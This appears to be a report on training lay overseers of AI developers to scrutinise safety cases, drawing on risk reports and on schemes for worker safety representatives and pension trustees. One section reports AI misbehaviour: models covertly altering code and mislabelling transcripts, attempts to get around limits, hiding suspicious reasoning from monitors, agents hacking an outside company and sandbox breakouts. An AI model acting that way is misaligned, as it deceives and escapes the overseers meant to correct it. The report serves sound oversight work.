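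Anthropic used to rely more on tests. It had a set of research tasks meant to rule the danger out, because a model that failed them almost certainly couldn't speed up research much. Opus 5 exceeded the top human thresholds on all but two. In one task, it made code run about 449 times faster; a 300-fold speedup counts as equal to 40 hours of human effort. Passing these tests doesn't prove that a model can automate research, but it removes a reason to believe it can't, so Anthropic stopped relying on them. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi complained that the company was now "going on vibes", with no sign of a fix.

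The benchmark index has another weakness as evidence. Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error, so Anthropic saw no sign of further acceleration. But both models are above the trend line for models before Mythos Preview, so the comparison doesn't show whether progress had already accelerated. Anthropic concedes that the picture is "not conclusive". The index also can't show why models improved, because either more computing power or help from AI could raise the scores.

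Anthropic could truthfully report that the pace of its research had not doubled even if AI had made it 1.9 times as fast, enough to do a year's work in a little over six months. The company describes the actual acceleration as meaningful and concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement. It publishes little of the data, for competitive reasons. A trustee or director may be able to see the estimate in confidence, and she should ask how it has changed since the last report.

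For Opus 5.5, Anthropic added that external testing had produced findings consistent with its conclusion. METR (2026) examined whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had ten business days of access for its capability tests, which used five tasks. It drafted the summary, gave Anthropic a chance to edit it and approved the final text. But METR stated that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold, so its findings do not confirm Anthropic's conclusion, even though they are consistent with it.

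The claim is plausible, but it depends mostly on the company's own judgement and on data that outsiders can't see. Anthropic seems to recognise the problem. According to a report carried by Webull, the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but was less confident of this than in its earlier reports.

### What the ratings mean, and who decides

In the July card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as very low, though higher than for models before Mythos Preview. In its August risk report, the company raised the rating to "low". It repeated that rating on 1 September in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and kept it for Opus 5.5. Someone who read only the latest card might find "low" reassuring and miss that the rated risk had risen.

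Anthropic explained that incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. But *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported that the model had the best results so far on the company's automated audit of behaviour. The two statements are compatible, because a risk rating depends on how far the developer trusts its tests as well as on the scores.

"Threshold not reached" can also mislead because a capability threshold concerns only what a model can do, while the danger also depends on the safeguards. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such thresholds from a risk tolerance, the amount of risk people are willing to accept. The US aviation regulator sets its tolerance at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. AI developers have not set such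 a definite tolerance. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve developers below 25% on defining one, and found thresholds that depend on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions.

Developers can also change their thresholds. In its August report, Anthropic listed updates since the previous report to its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. An overseer who reads "not reached" in two successive reports should check whether the threshold changed between them.

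The effect of "cannot rule out" depends on what the developer does when in doubt. OpenAI treated doubt about Astra as a reason to act. It said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its work on safeguards had become more urgent because of preliminary evidence that the model "may meet" the Critical threshold.

Anthropic has not always resolved doubt about a model's capabilities in the same way. It found it hard to say with full confidence whether Opus 5 could significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, so it assumed that the model could. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, which normally require rare expertise. An overseer should ask which way the developer decides when the evidence is unclear, and why.

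She should also ask which evidence decided the developer's conclusion. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5, or slightly better, on automated biology tests. Anthropic still considered it the weaker model, partly because of a trial in which models planned a protein-design project. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, while one run of an early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 and another delivered none. Three runs are very little evidence. Anthropic gave Opus 5 lighter biological safeguards than Fable 5, and thezvi asked why Fable needed the stronger safeguards if Opus did not. In September, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the stronger safeguards.

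For now, developers decide what these phrases mean. OpenAI (2026) describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation for how it defines its approach to the most serious risks. Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should set the tolerance through a democratically legitimate process and that, until then, developers should at least publish their own. OpenAI has called for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

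A committee can ask management what probability it means by "low". For example, Campos and colleagues suggest a 10% limit on the yearly chance that a language model helps someone to damage critical infrastructure. Many overseers would find 10% far too high, but they could not object to that figure if the developer had only written "low".

### Technical ideas a lay overseer needs

Some gaps in an argument are hard to see without technical knowledge. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The Indian Express noted in *How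 OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* that the guidelines do not cover the use of models inside the company or after release. The guidelines consist largely of a list of precautions. An overseer who receives such a list under the title "safety case" should ask for the argument that the precautions are enough.

She also needs to know that models can conceal or misrepresent what they are doing. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, frontier models covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence later outcomes. Otherwise, she may accept a model's account of its own behaviour as independent evidence. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reported that in one evaluation the model tried to get around its limits about 85% less often than Opus 5. Anthropic added that every attempt was minor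 and self-reported. Self-reports are reassuring only if the testers had another way to find attempts the model did not mention.

Developers also look for signs of trouble in the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. But if the software that scores a model during training also penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to stop writing such thoughts without changing its behaviour. OpenAI therefore recommends hiding the reasoning from automated graders, according to The Indian Express. An overseer who doesn't know this could make misbehaviour harder to detect by asking management to train the model not to write suspicious reasoning.

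Containment limits what a model can reach if it misbehaves, usually by running it in a sandbox, a closed computing environment. The common mistake is to assume the sandbox works without asking for evidence. After its own agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It now cuts its training systems off from the live internet and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. An overseer can ask when the models last tried and how far they got.

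Containment also loosens once employees start to use a model for real work, so overseers should recognize that the danger can begin before public release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures during limited internal use that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access while it built new tests and controls.

Safeguards against misuse stop people from getting dangerous help. For Opus 5, Anthropic uses a probe that examines the model's internal activity in all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second model, which helps decide whether to block them. A reader who confuses these safeguards with the model's own refusals can misjudge a test. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model in the comparison.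 How alarming that is depends on how well the safeguards work, so an overseer also needs the results with them switched on. Even perfect safeguards against misuse would not show that the model behaves well on ordinary tasks.

### The Nimrod Review and faulty arguments

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, which the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the Nimrod Review (2009), concluded that a safety case prepared with proper care would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss.

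BAE Systems left many hazards open or unclassified and did not make this clear to the ministry. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed the work without reading BAE's reports, and the ministry's project team accepted it. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A reader with no knowledge of fuel systems could have noticed some of these failures by asking for the list of open hazards, or by asking the adviser which reports it had read.

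Readers also have to watch for faulty reasoning. William Greenwell, John Knight, Michael Holloway and Jacob Pease surveyed real safety arguments for *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), which they wrote for professionals who may have no training in logic. The fallacies they list include circular reasoning and leaving out key evidence. A circular argument about AI might be that a model never hides its misbehaviour, because nobody has caught it hiding any. The survey suggests that finished safety arguments can still contain fallacies, but it does not measure how often reviewers catch them. Tests in which reviewers read arguments with deliberately planted flaws could measure this.

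### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and may overlook evidence that it isn't. The Nimrod case fits this objection well. Leveson would rather engineers look for ways the system could cause harm.

Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases", to turn attention towards what could go wrong, and making them shorter and easier to understand. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute developed a method that deals with the bias more directly. The writer lists reasons why each claim might be false and must try to eliminate each one. Any that remain stay in view. The method still depends on someone thinking of the right reasons, and a writer who wants approval may not look very hard for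 them.

A reviewer whose job is to attack the argument is therefore a stronger safeguard, if she is independent and reads all of it. The evidence in this debate seems to come more from accidents and reasoning than from experiments, so nobody can say how much bias such a review removes. Bowman and colleagues published their reviewers' criticisms alongside the pilot report. Anthropic's August 2026 report included a review by Claude, which is the company's own model and not an outside reviewer. According to thezvi, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of that report but had not done so. A trustee can request a review without being able to find the flaws herself.

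## How training for worker representatives is designed

Worker representatives have questioned managers about technical risks for decades, often without having had technical careers. Some are safety representatives, chosen by colleagues or a union to inspect hazards and raise them with the employer. Others sit on works councils, which are elected bodies of employees with legal rights to information and a say in workplace decisions. Employee directors are board members whom the workforce elects or nominates. Many countries entitle these people to training, usually in paid working time. The White House accord includes no similar entitlement for the board committees that are supposed to oversee AI developers.

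### Who gets the training, and for how long

In Britain, a union that the employer recognises can appoint safety representatives from among the staff. Under *The Safety Representatives and Safety Committees Regulations 1977* (1977), the employer must give them paid time off for whatever training is "reasonable in all the circumstances", but the regulations set no number of hours. The basic course from the TUC, Britain's trade union federation, takes about 26 to 34 hours over eight weeks. The Manchester College's *NOCN L1 Certificate for Trade Union Health and Safety Representatives*, an introductory course with similar aims, takes one day a week for ten weeks.

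In Norway, almost every workplace must have an elected safety representative, and the Norwegian Labour Inspection Authority's *Regulations concerning Organisation, Management and Employee Participation* require at least 40 hours of training. The employer and employees can agree on less if both think the hazards justify it. Managers and workers on the working environment committee, where the employer and employees have equal numbers, also take this training.

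Ontario also trains both worker and employer representatives. The Government of Ontario's *Training joint health and safety committee members* explains that most workplaces with 20 or more workers need a joint health and safety committee, with at least one certified member from each side. Under the current standard, set out in the government's *July 2026 changes*, Part One of the training takes 19.5 hours and covers law and general method. Part Two takes 13 hours and covers hazards in the member's own workplace, and a later refresher takes 6.5 hours.

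Most of Australia follows a model law that gives health and safety representatives a five-day course, with a day's refresher each year.

| Scheme | Time | Who pays | Who chooses the course | Test | Powers that depend on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British union safety representatives | No fixed length; TUC basic course 26–34 hours | Employer pays wages; public funds often pay for tuition | The union | No legal pass mark | None |
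| Norwegian safety representatives | At least 40 hours, unless both sides agree on less | Employer | Both sides settle the details; representatives may take union courses | None required | None |
| Ontario certified committee members | 32.5 hours, plus refresher | Employer | Employer, after consulting the committee, from approved programmes | 75% pass mark in Part One, practical exercise in Part Two | Certified members' power to stop dangerous work |
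| Australian health and safety representatives | Five days, plus refresher | Employer | The representative, from approved courses | None in the model law | Issuing improvement notices and directing workers to stop dangerous work |
| German works council members | As long as the work requires | Employer | The works council | None required | None |
| French employee directors | At least 40 hours a year | Company | The board | None required | None |

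Most of the basic safety courses total about a working week, but this is weak evidence of a consensus on how much training a lay person needs. The Government of Ontario, for example, explains its minimum hours only as a way to ensure enough time to deliver the programme. The courses may be this length simply because employers will not tolerate longer ones.

### Who chooses the course

In Britain, employers pay safety representatives for their time in training but do not control the course content. The Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, publishes a code of practice under which representatives attend basic courses approved by the Trades Union Congress or their own union. The union tells management which course it has chosen, normally with a few weeks' notice, and provides the syllabus if management asks.

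Where there is no recognised union, the employer has to arrange training for elected representatives and pay its reasonable costs. The TUC's *Time off for training* objects that these representatives learn from management or its consultants and are therefore "less able to challenge what management tell them". The TUC has an interest in this argument because it runs competing courses, but the argument is plausible, since a trainer who depends on the employer for repeat business has a reason to leave out awkward questions.

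Norwegian law gives representatives the right to attend courses run by employees' organisations, at the employer's expense. If an employer plans no training, or too little for the conditions at the workplace, the Labour Inspection Authority can order more and decide what it must contain.

In Ontario, a public official, the Chief Prevention Officer, controls quality by approving both the programmes and the organisations that teach them. The employer selects the hazards for Part Two after assessing the workplace, which it should do in consultation with the committee. An employer could still steer members away from an embarrassing hazard, but the members would see it doing so.

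### What the courses teach

Ontario's unusually detailed syllabus teaches members a general process rather than trying to cover every hazard. They learn to recognise a hazard, assess it, control it and evaluate whether the control works. In Part One they practise finding passages in the legislation, inspect for hazards, write a report and work through an accident investigation, learning how to interview people and take notes. They also rehearse a committee discussion through a role play or case study.

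Some of this training covers work close to what an overseer of an AI developer has to do. Members learn what to consider when they review the strategy and results of tests for exposure to harmful substances. They also learn the terms used in the results, such as "threshold limit value" and "time weighted average". If a factory reports that solvent in the air averaged less than the legal limit over a shift, a trained member should know to ask about short peaks, which have a separate limit. She needs to know that both limits exist, but she can ask without being a chemist. The syllabus also covers when to consult an expert.

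In Part Two, members apply the process to at least six hazards relevant to their workplace. For at least one of these hazards, they must draft an action plan and recommendations to the employer, which management can accept or refuse.

Norway's course covers similar topics, with more weight on psychological and organisational conditions. Participants learn to carry out a simple risk assessment, and those whose workplaces use hazardous chemicals or biological materials also learn about the health risks. The TUC's course has four modules, on the representative's role, organising, law, and preventing accidents and illness. It teaches negotiation, and one of its stated aims is to help representatives "grow the union", which a course for independent directors would not need.

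### Exams and the power to stop work

Ontario's is the only one of the six schemes with a pass mark. Learners must score at least 75% on a standardised evaluation at the end of Part One. The training provider marks it and must offer coaching or other support to anyone who fails. Part Two ends with a practical activity, such as a case study, in which the learner assesses a hazard and drafts a recommendation.

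Once certified, a worker member and an employer member can together direct the employer to stop work or stop using a machine. In certain circumstances, one of them can do so alone.

Australia's model law also makes powers conditional on training. A representative must complete the five-day course before she can issue a provisional improvement notice or direct workers to stop dangerous work. The notice is a written demand that the employer put right what she believes is a breach of safety law.

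Norway lets its representatives stop work without any such condition. Under Lovdata's *Act relating to the working environment, working hours and employment protection, etc* (2005), a safety representative may halt work if she considers that it puts life or health in immediate danger and nothing else can avert the danger. She must report the halt to the employer without delay, and work stays stopped until the Labour Inspection Authority decides whether it can continue. She is not liable for the company's losses.

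The case for the Australian approach is that stopping work is expensive, and employers are more likely to accept the decision from someone who has learned when it is justified. But an employer can keep a representative powerless by delaying her course. Australian law limits this tactic by requiring the employer to release her for training within three months of her request. Norway avoids the problem by letting representatives stop work only in emergencies and having an outside authority correct mistakes.

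Under the 1977 regulations, British representatives can investigate hazards and complaints, inspect the workplace every three months, and copy safety documents that the employer must keep by law, but they have no power to stop work. The employer must consult them in good time about the health and safety consequences of new technology. They have these rights from appointment, whether or not they have taken a course.

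### German works councils and the AI expert

German works councils have more influence over technology than British safety representatives do. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technical systems, including many AI tools, that could monitor employees' conduct or performance.

Section 37(6) of the Act gives council members paid time off for training that their council work requires, and the employer covers the cost. New members usually start with law. *Workshops for Work Councils*, from the Berlin branch of the metalworkers' union IG Metall, lists four-day introductory seminars for 2026 on labour law, the Act and co-determination (the council's right to share in certain decisions).

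Labour law was also the top training need in a survey of 4,400 representatives described in Center of Cooperation RUB/IGM's *Looking back on LABOR.A 2025* (2025). Women took part in training less often because of time constraints, even though the law guarantees paid release from work. Oliver Venzke, who works on training at the chemical and energy workers' union IGBCE, said that councils' knowledge had declined and that members learned much of it only when they needed it.

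AI systems are hard to learn about at short notice, but section 80(3) of Germany's Works Constitution Act lets a works council consult an outside expert where necessary. Since 2021, employers have not been able to dispute the need for an expert when the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, because the Act treats one as necessary. *Human-centered AI through employee participation* (Haipeter, Wannöffel and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a right that needs no permission from management. That overstates it, because the council must still agree the details with the employer, such as who the expert is and what she will charge.

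Haipeter and colleagues report conflicts in which employers tried to limit the term "AI" to self-learning systems, which would have given the council less say. An AI developer could hardly claim that its models are not AI, but it could try to define a word such as "deployment" narrowly if an overseer's rights depended on it.

European Works Councils represent employees of companies that operate in several European Union member states. The EU's 2025 revision of the directive on these councils requires management to pay the reasonable costs of members' training and of experts, including legal experts.

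### Learning about AI in practice

Some of the training on AI takes place inside companies, alongside negotiations. At IBM Germany, works council members attended a series of workshops on the technical basis of AI with human resources staff and the company's own IT specialists. They also used the workshops to collect topics for a company agreement on AI, reached in 2020. The agreement focuses on ensuring that humans make decisions and on preventing discrimination. Haipeter and colleagues do not give a detailed syllabus or the number of hours.

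They describe an IG Metall project, "Arbeit 2020" (Work 2020), more fully. It dealt with digital technology in general. Union officials and outside consultants ran up to ten workshops at each workplace. With employees' help, the works council first mapped which digital systems the workplace used. It then picked out important problems, such as threats to jobs or gaps in skills, and raised them with management. Nearly 100 companies took part, and about 20 of the councils signed agreements. These mostly gave councils rights to take part in later decisions instead of setting rules for particular technologies. The figures do not show how many councils would have won an agreement without the workshops.

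Haipeter and colleagues found the most developed arrangement at Deutsche Telekom, a telecommunications company with more than 90,000 employees in Germany. Its group works council, which represents staff across the whole group, negotiates on AI and signed an "AI Manifesto" with management in October 2022. The agreement forbids using AI to analyse or influence employees' emotions, and requires humans to make decisions that significantly affect individual staff.

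The manifesto requires management to inform the council early about a planned system, including its data sources, how the company will check its quality, and what it will do in an emergency. The two sides then draw up a profile of the system. A joint group of experts from management and the works council receives the methods and results of the system's training and tests. The council also grades each system by its potential to harm employees:

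- **Level 1** covers systems with little or no potential for harm, which need no special rules.
- **Level 2** covers systems that could, for example, reduce employees' freedom to make decisions. Management must explain the system and assess its risks.
- **Levels 3 and 4** cover systems with greater potential for harm, such as sensors that record employees' behaviour. They need approval in advance, and the council may seek to prohibit them.
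- **Level 5** covers systems the council considers unacceptable, such as those that could monitor performance and affect pay. It may agree to one if an evaluation shows that the system can't be used in that way.

If the profile reveals a problem, the two sides renegotiate the relevant parts of the company's general agreement on IT. Otherwise the system goes ahead under the existing rules, so they don't have to write a new agreement for every tool. This also lets managers introduce harmless systems faster. Council members told the researchers that they had rarely used their veto, and that when they had, it was often because of a misunderstanding.

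The company pays for members of the council's IT committee to receive continuous training for this work. They also talk regularly to the employee representatives on the supervisory board.

The case suggests that lay representatives can take part in technical decisions about AI before a company makes them. It does not show that the decisions were better, or that training gave the council its influence. Haipeter and colleagues relied on company agreements and interviews with council members, and three of the four researchers work at an office that Ruhr University Bochum shares with the union IG Metall. They acknowledge that the arrangement was still in a learning phase a year after the signing. Nearly 80% of Telekom's staff belong to a union, and the company's size allows council members to specialise. Most of the studies the researchers review found that works councils elsewhere mainly react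 to digital projects, and that those in smaller companies often lack the time and technical knowledge to do more.

### Employee directors

Employee directors do work closer to that of AI overseers, because they sit on the board that supervises management. Since 2019, French law has entitled them to at least 40 hours of training a year at the company's expense, twice the earlier minimum. That comes to 160 hours over a four-year term, four times the length of the Norwegian safety course.

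German law requires members of a company's supervisory board to have a minimum level of knowledge. Large German companies have such a board to appoint and monitor the managers, and in companies with more than 2,000 employees, the workforce elects half of its members. In a case the Federal Court of Justice decided in 1982, a supervisory board member at the department store company Hertie wanted an outside expert to examine the auditor's report for him. The court held that members have no general right to such help. Every member must have, or acquire, the minimum knowledge and skill to understand and judge all ordinary business without outside assistance. A member can still take advice on a particular question that the board cannot answer from its own resources.

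The same standard applies to a banker elected by shareholders and a shop assistant elected by her colleagues. This is why training matters so much to employee directors, who may never have read a set of accounts before. It also means that a board member can't rely on experts as a works council can. The council may call in an expert to assess AI because its members are presumed unable to do this alone, whereas under the Hertie ruling board members are presumed able to handle the company's normal business, or to learn how.

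### What employers object to

Employers who resist training usually argue that it costs too much or that the representative does not need it. British law deals with cost partly by limiting what employers owe to wages for the time spent training. A public fund, the Adult Skills Fund, pays for courses such as the one in Manchester. Unions should also keep the number of representatives away at once reasonable. But according to the TUC, employers can't save money by making people train in their own time. In a 1999 case against Neath Port Talbot council, a part-time worker who attended a full-time course won the right to the same pay for it as a full-time colleague.

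A 1997 appeal ruling held that training can be reasonable without being strictly necessary. South West Trains had refused to pay a safety representative named Rama to attend a union course, because he could do his job without it. A tribunal agreed with the company, but had to reconsider the case after Rama won his appeal. A later ruling listed factors to consider, including the contents of the course, whether it would help the representative with her particular functions, and whether the employer could manage while she was away. The TUC describes another case, in which an employer refused training because there was no "business case" for it. The tribunal rejected that test, as well as the argument that an office is too safe to justify much training.

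A representative whose employer refuses time off has three months to complain to a tribunal, which can award compensation, but she may win long after the course has started. Norway's remedy is faster in principle because its inspectorate can order the training directly.

Confidentiality is a more serious objection, since a trained representative can understand more of what she reads and may ask for more documents. The British regulations let an employer withhold information, such as a secret recipe, if releasing it would cause "substantial injury" to the business. This exception does not apply if the injury would come only from what the information reveals about health and safety, such as the fact that an ingredient is poisoning people.

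Norway's regulations let the representative see what she needs for her work but require her to protect trade secrets. She may, however, disclose them when this is necessary to inform affected employees, or members of the company's own bodies, about accidents or health hazards. This approach suits technical oversight better than withholding documents, because someone who has not seen a document cannot judge whether management was right to withhold it.

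### What would carry over to AI developers

A developer could copy several of these features without any change in the law. It could pay its overseers for the time they spend in training and start the course as soon as they take up the role, as the British and Norwegian rules require for safety representatives. A trustee who joined just before a release as quick as GPT-6 Astra's could not wait months for a course. The developer could also adopt Ontario's two-part structure. Overseers would first learn a general method for reading safety evidence, then apply it to at least six risks from the company's own recent reports and draft a recommendation to management on one of them.

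A charter could just as easily borrow the German rule on experts by stating that outside advice is always necessary when a trust or committee assesses a new frontier model. Managers could then negotiate an adviser's fee or her access to secrets, but not whether the overseers need her.

Making an overseer's powers depend on an exam would be riskier at an AI developer. In Ontario a public official approves the course, and in Australia the employer has a deadline for releasing the representative. Without similar protections, a developer's managers could postpone a critic's training to delay her vote as a trustee, or fill the exam with questions that favour their view of safety. Norway's alternative would also be hard to transfer, because it relies on an inspectorate to decide quickly whether work can resume. A committee that delays a model has no comparable body to settle the dispute.

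Other features depend on workers or their unions choosing the representative. A British union can select a representative's course because she acts for its members. Trustees and independent directors do not represent a membership like this, so someone else outside management would have to select their courses. Telekom's managers share test results with the works council partly because a law about employees requires the council's consent for some systems. Safety representatives also do not have a director's legal duties. The British regulations impose no duties on them as representatives, and the Health and Safety Executive promises not to prosecute them for how they perform the role.

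The number of training hours is the feature most likely to mislead, because these courses teach law and method to people who already know the workplace. A British safety representative should normally have worked for the employer, or in similar employment, for two years before appointment, and Norwegian representatives must have experience and knowledge of the company's working conditions. A retired judge or general who joins an AI developer's board may be good at law and method but has never seen the work. Forty hours of training might teach her the vocabulary, but probably wouldn't give her the familiarity with the work that Norwegian representatives are expected to have before their course.

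The Hertie standard applies to every board member, elected or not, and requires them to understand the company's ordinary business themselves, which for a shop means stock, leases and accounts. It is German law and does not bind the American developers. A director of one who met the standard would arguably have to understand the decision about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, since that is part of the ordinary business of a company that releases a new frontier model every few months.

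## How directors and trustees are trained in other high-stakes fields

The German court in the Hertie case decided how much a board member must understand, but not how she should learn it. Other fields have more specific arrangements. British law gives each pension trustee a personal duty to understand pensions, while European bank rules also cover the board's collective knowledge. EU law requires directors to train in one technical risk, cybersecurity, and nuclear companies send executives to university for weeks. Members of committees that monitor clinical trials mostly prepare by studying the trial itself.

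### British pension trustees

Trustees of British workplace pension schemes look after about £1.5 trillion for over 40 million members, according to the UK government's *Trust-based pension schemes* (2025). Some are professionals, and others are lay trustees nominated by the employer or the members, usually unpaid volunteers without pension qualifications. Lay trustees are the closest match to lay overseers of AI developers because they have to act on an actuary's calculations they could not have made themselves.

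A pension scheme that must pay out £1 million in 20 years needs £1 million ÷ 1.05²⁰ today, or about £377,000, if its investments grow by 5% a year. If they grow by 4%, it needs about £456,000. A scheme that holds £400,000 has a surplus at 5% and a deficit at 4%. A trustee doesn't have to be able to do this calculation, but she does have to know that the growth rate is an assumption, that somebody chose it, and that changing it by one percentage point can turn a surplus into a deficit. An overseer reading an AI developer's risk report has to look for assumptions that could change its conclusion in the same way.

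Section 247 of the Pensions Act 2004 requires every pension trustee to be "conversant" with their own scheme's documents, including its rules and its statements on investment and funding. Trustees must also have "knowledge and understanding" of pensions and trust law and of the principles of funding and investment. The Act doesn't set training hours or an exam, and requires only as much knowledge as trustees need to do the job properly.

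Section 248 of the *Pensions Act 2004* requires a company that acts as a trustee to make sure that each person who does the work knows the scheme's documents. Under section 249, a trustee's functions include any that she has because she is a trustee, which makes it hard for her to argue that understanding funding was a colleague's job. The duties apply to schemes with more than twelve members, according to The Pensions Regulator's *A quick guide to Trustee knowledge and understanding*.

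The Pensions Regulator's *Knowledge and understanding* (2024) lists what trustees should know to carry out these broad duties. They need a "working knowledge" of each item relevant to their scheme, which means knowing it well enough to use it when needed. Many items are technical, such as the risks of different investments and the principles of matching a scheme's assets to what it owes. Others concern power and procedure, such as the balance of power between trustees and the employer, what advisers are responsible for, and when trustees need professional advice. An equivalent list for a member of Anthropic's trust would presumably include the trust agreement and the company's safety policy as well as some machine learning.

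### The toolkit and the six-month deadline

The Pensions Regulator offers trustees a free online course, the *Trustee toolkit*, with 12 modules and 12 assessments. It puts the total study time at 18 to 22 hours, although the average times for the modules add up to just over 17. No trustee of an ordinary scheme needs all 12 modules. The five core modules take about seven hours. Trustees of a defined benefit scheme, which promises members a set level of pension, add four modules that take another six and a half hours. These cover how to value what the scheme owes, how assumptions affect that valuation, and how to use projections and scenarios. Trustees of a defined contribution scheme, where the pension depends on how each member's savings grow, add only two modules, which take three hours.

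The Pensions Regulator's course follows a fictional trustee board as it makes decisions about its scheme. Learners can work through these scenarios and take a technical tutorial on each topic as it comes up, or go straight to the tutorials. The scenarios give trustees a reason to learn each idea and, unlike a glossary, show them when it matters.

Modules have pass and distinction marks, and trustees can retake the tests. Completing the toolkit is good practice but not mandatory, and trustees can take an equivalent programme instead. The AMNT, an association of trustees nominated by scheme members, has offered an online course that prepares trustees of defined benefit schemes for the toolkit. It takes about eight hours over three mornings.

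In *Governance of knowledge and understanding* (2024), the Pensions Regulator expects trustees to start learning on appointment, if not before, and to show a basic level of knowledge within six months. According to Brightmine's *Occupational Pension Schemes (Trustees' Knowledge and Understanding) Regulations 2005 come into force*, the regulations suspend the legal knowledge requirement for an individual trustee's first six months. The suspension does not apply to professional trustees or people appointed for their expertise.

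However, a lay trustee's other responsibilities begin on her first day, so she may have to vote on a funding plan months before the law requires her to understand it. The same delay would be a bigger problem at an AI developer, which may release several models in six months.

After the first six months, trustees should review the gaps in their knowledge at least once a year and record what they did about them. The regulator has chosen not to require lay trustees to count hours or take a qualification. Laura Andrikopoulos of the consultancy Hymans Robertson welcomed that choice in Actuarial Post's *TPRs final response on Future of Governance consultation*, and thought the regulator's expectation of 15 hours was a reasonable guide.

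### Certificates, records and small schemes

The knowledge requirement for pension trustees tends to become a formality when training records substitute for knowledge. In some defined contribution schemes, the chair must publish an annual statement, which the law firm Irwin Mitchell says must set out how the board meets the requirement. The chair can list courses and dates without showing that anyone on the board would notice a doubtful assumption.

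The toolkit's published results have the same weakness. The Pensions Regulator reports that 96% of trustees felt more confident as a direct result of the toolkit, 98% of users would recommend it, and trustees have passed more than 200,000 modules. These figures suggest that the course is popular and accessible. But a trustee can become more confident without getting better at judging an actuary's report, and she may then ask fewer questions.

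It is also unclear how many trustees meet the standard. The UK's *Government response to 'Pension trustee skills, capability and culture'* (2023) reported a consensus that, collectively, most did. However, only 11 of the 81 responses to the public call for evidence came from trustees, while 17 came from consultants. Respondents thought small schemes with only lay trustees were less likely to meet the requirements, and most saw lack of time as the main barrier to improvement.

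Surveys of pension schemes show a similar pattern. In one, 93% of defined contribution schemes with a professional trustee reported that their board had good knowledge and skills to consider a diversified range of investments, against 43% of schemes without one. These figures are self-reported, and some of the gap may come from size, because larger schemes are more likely to have professional trustees and also rate their boards higher.

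Enforcement is rare. The regulator can suspend a trustee, prohibit her from serving or appoint someone else with exclusive powers. In the year before the government's December 2025 consultation, it prohibited one person and suspended nobody. To prohibit a trustee, it must be satisfied, through a process much like a court case, that she is not "fit and proper". Failing to study would not necessarily be enough. The government says the regulator can often get the right outcome by negotiating instead. But the regulator has had no complete register of trustees, which makes it difficult to check which trustees have studied.

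A&O Shearman's *UK Pensions* (2026) describes a case that suggests what can go wrong. T Groocock & Co, a loss-making family firm in the shoe trade with two pension schemes, moved its business into a new subsidiary but kept a valuable property, then sold the subsidiary for £1. The trustees agreed to make the subsidiary responsible for the pensions, and they took independent advice only after the parties had agreed the main terms. The subsidiary and its buyer went into insolvent liquidation in 2021, and the schemes recovered 17 pence in the pound.

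The regulator considered the insolvency foreseeable because the companies involved were already losing money. It pursued the firm, its directors and its shareholders for compensation, and reached a settlement in April 2026. The account doesn't include details of the trustees' training. "When to take advice" is on the syllabus, but these trustees took advice after they had already lost much of their bargaining power. An overseer who calls in an adviser just before a launch could easily be in the same position.

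In November 2026 the government announced reforms. Stapleton (2026), in *Government to develop new competency framework to 'empower' trustees*, reported that the government would work with the regulator and the industry to define what trustees should be able to do. According to A&O Shearman, chairs will have to assess the mix of skills on their boards, and the training will cover cyber security, data governance and AI. The government will also test by 2029 whether a directory of trustees is feasible. It had earlier proposed a directory that would show the regulator who had completed the toolkit.

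For now, the government has decided against making accreditation compulsory for trustees. Professional trustees already take exams to become accredited. The argument for requiring exams of volunteers too is that their mistakes cost savers as much as professionals' mistakes do. But exams could drive volunteers away and leave boards less diverse, and one industry survey found that 85% of trustees may retire within three years. An AI developer needs only a handful of overseers, so recruitment should be less of a problem, although Anthropic's trust has still had a vacancy.

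### Bank boards

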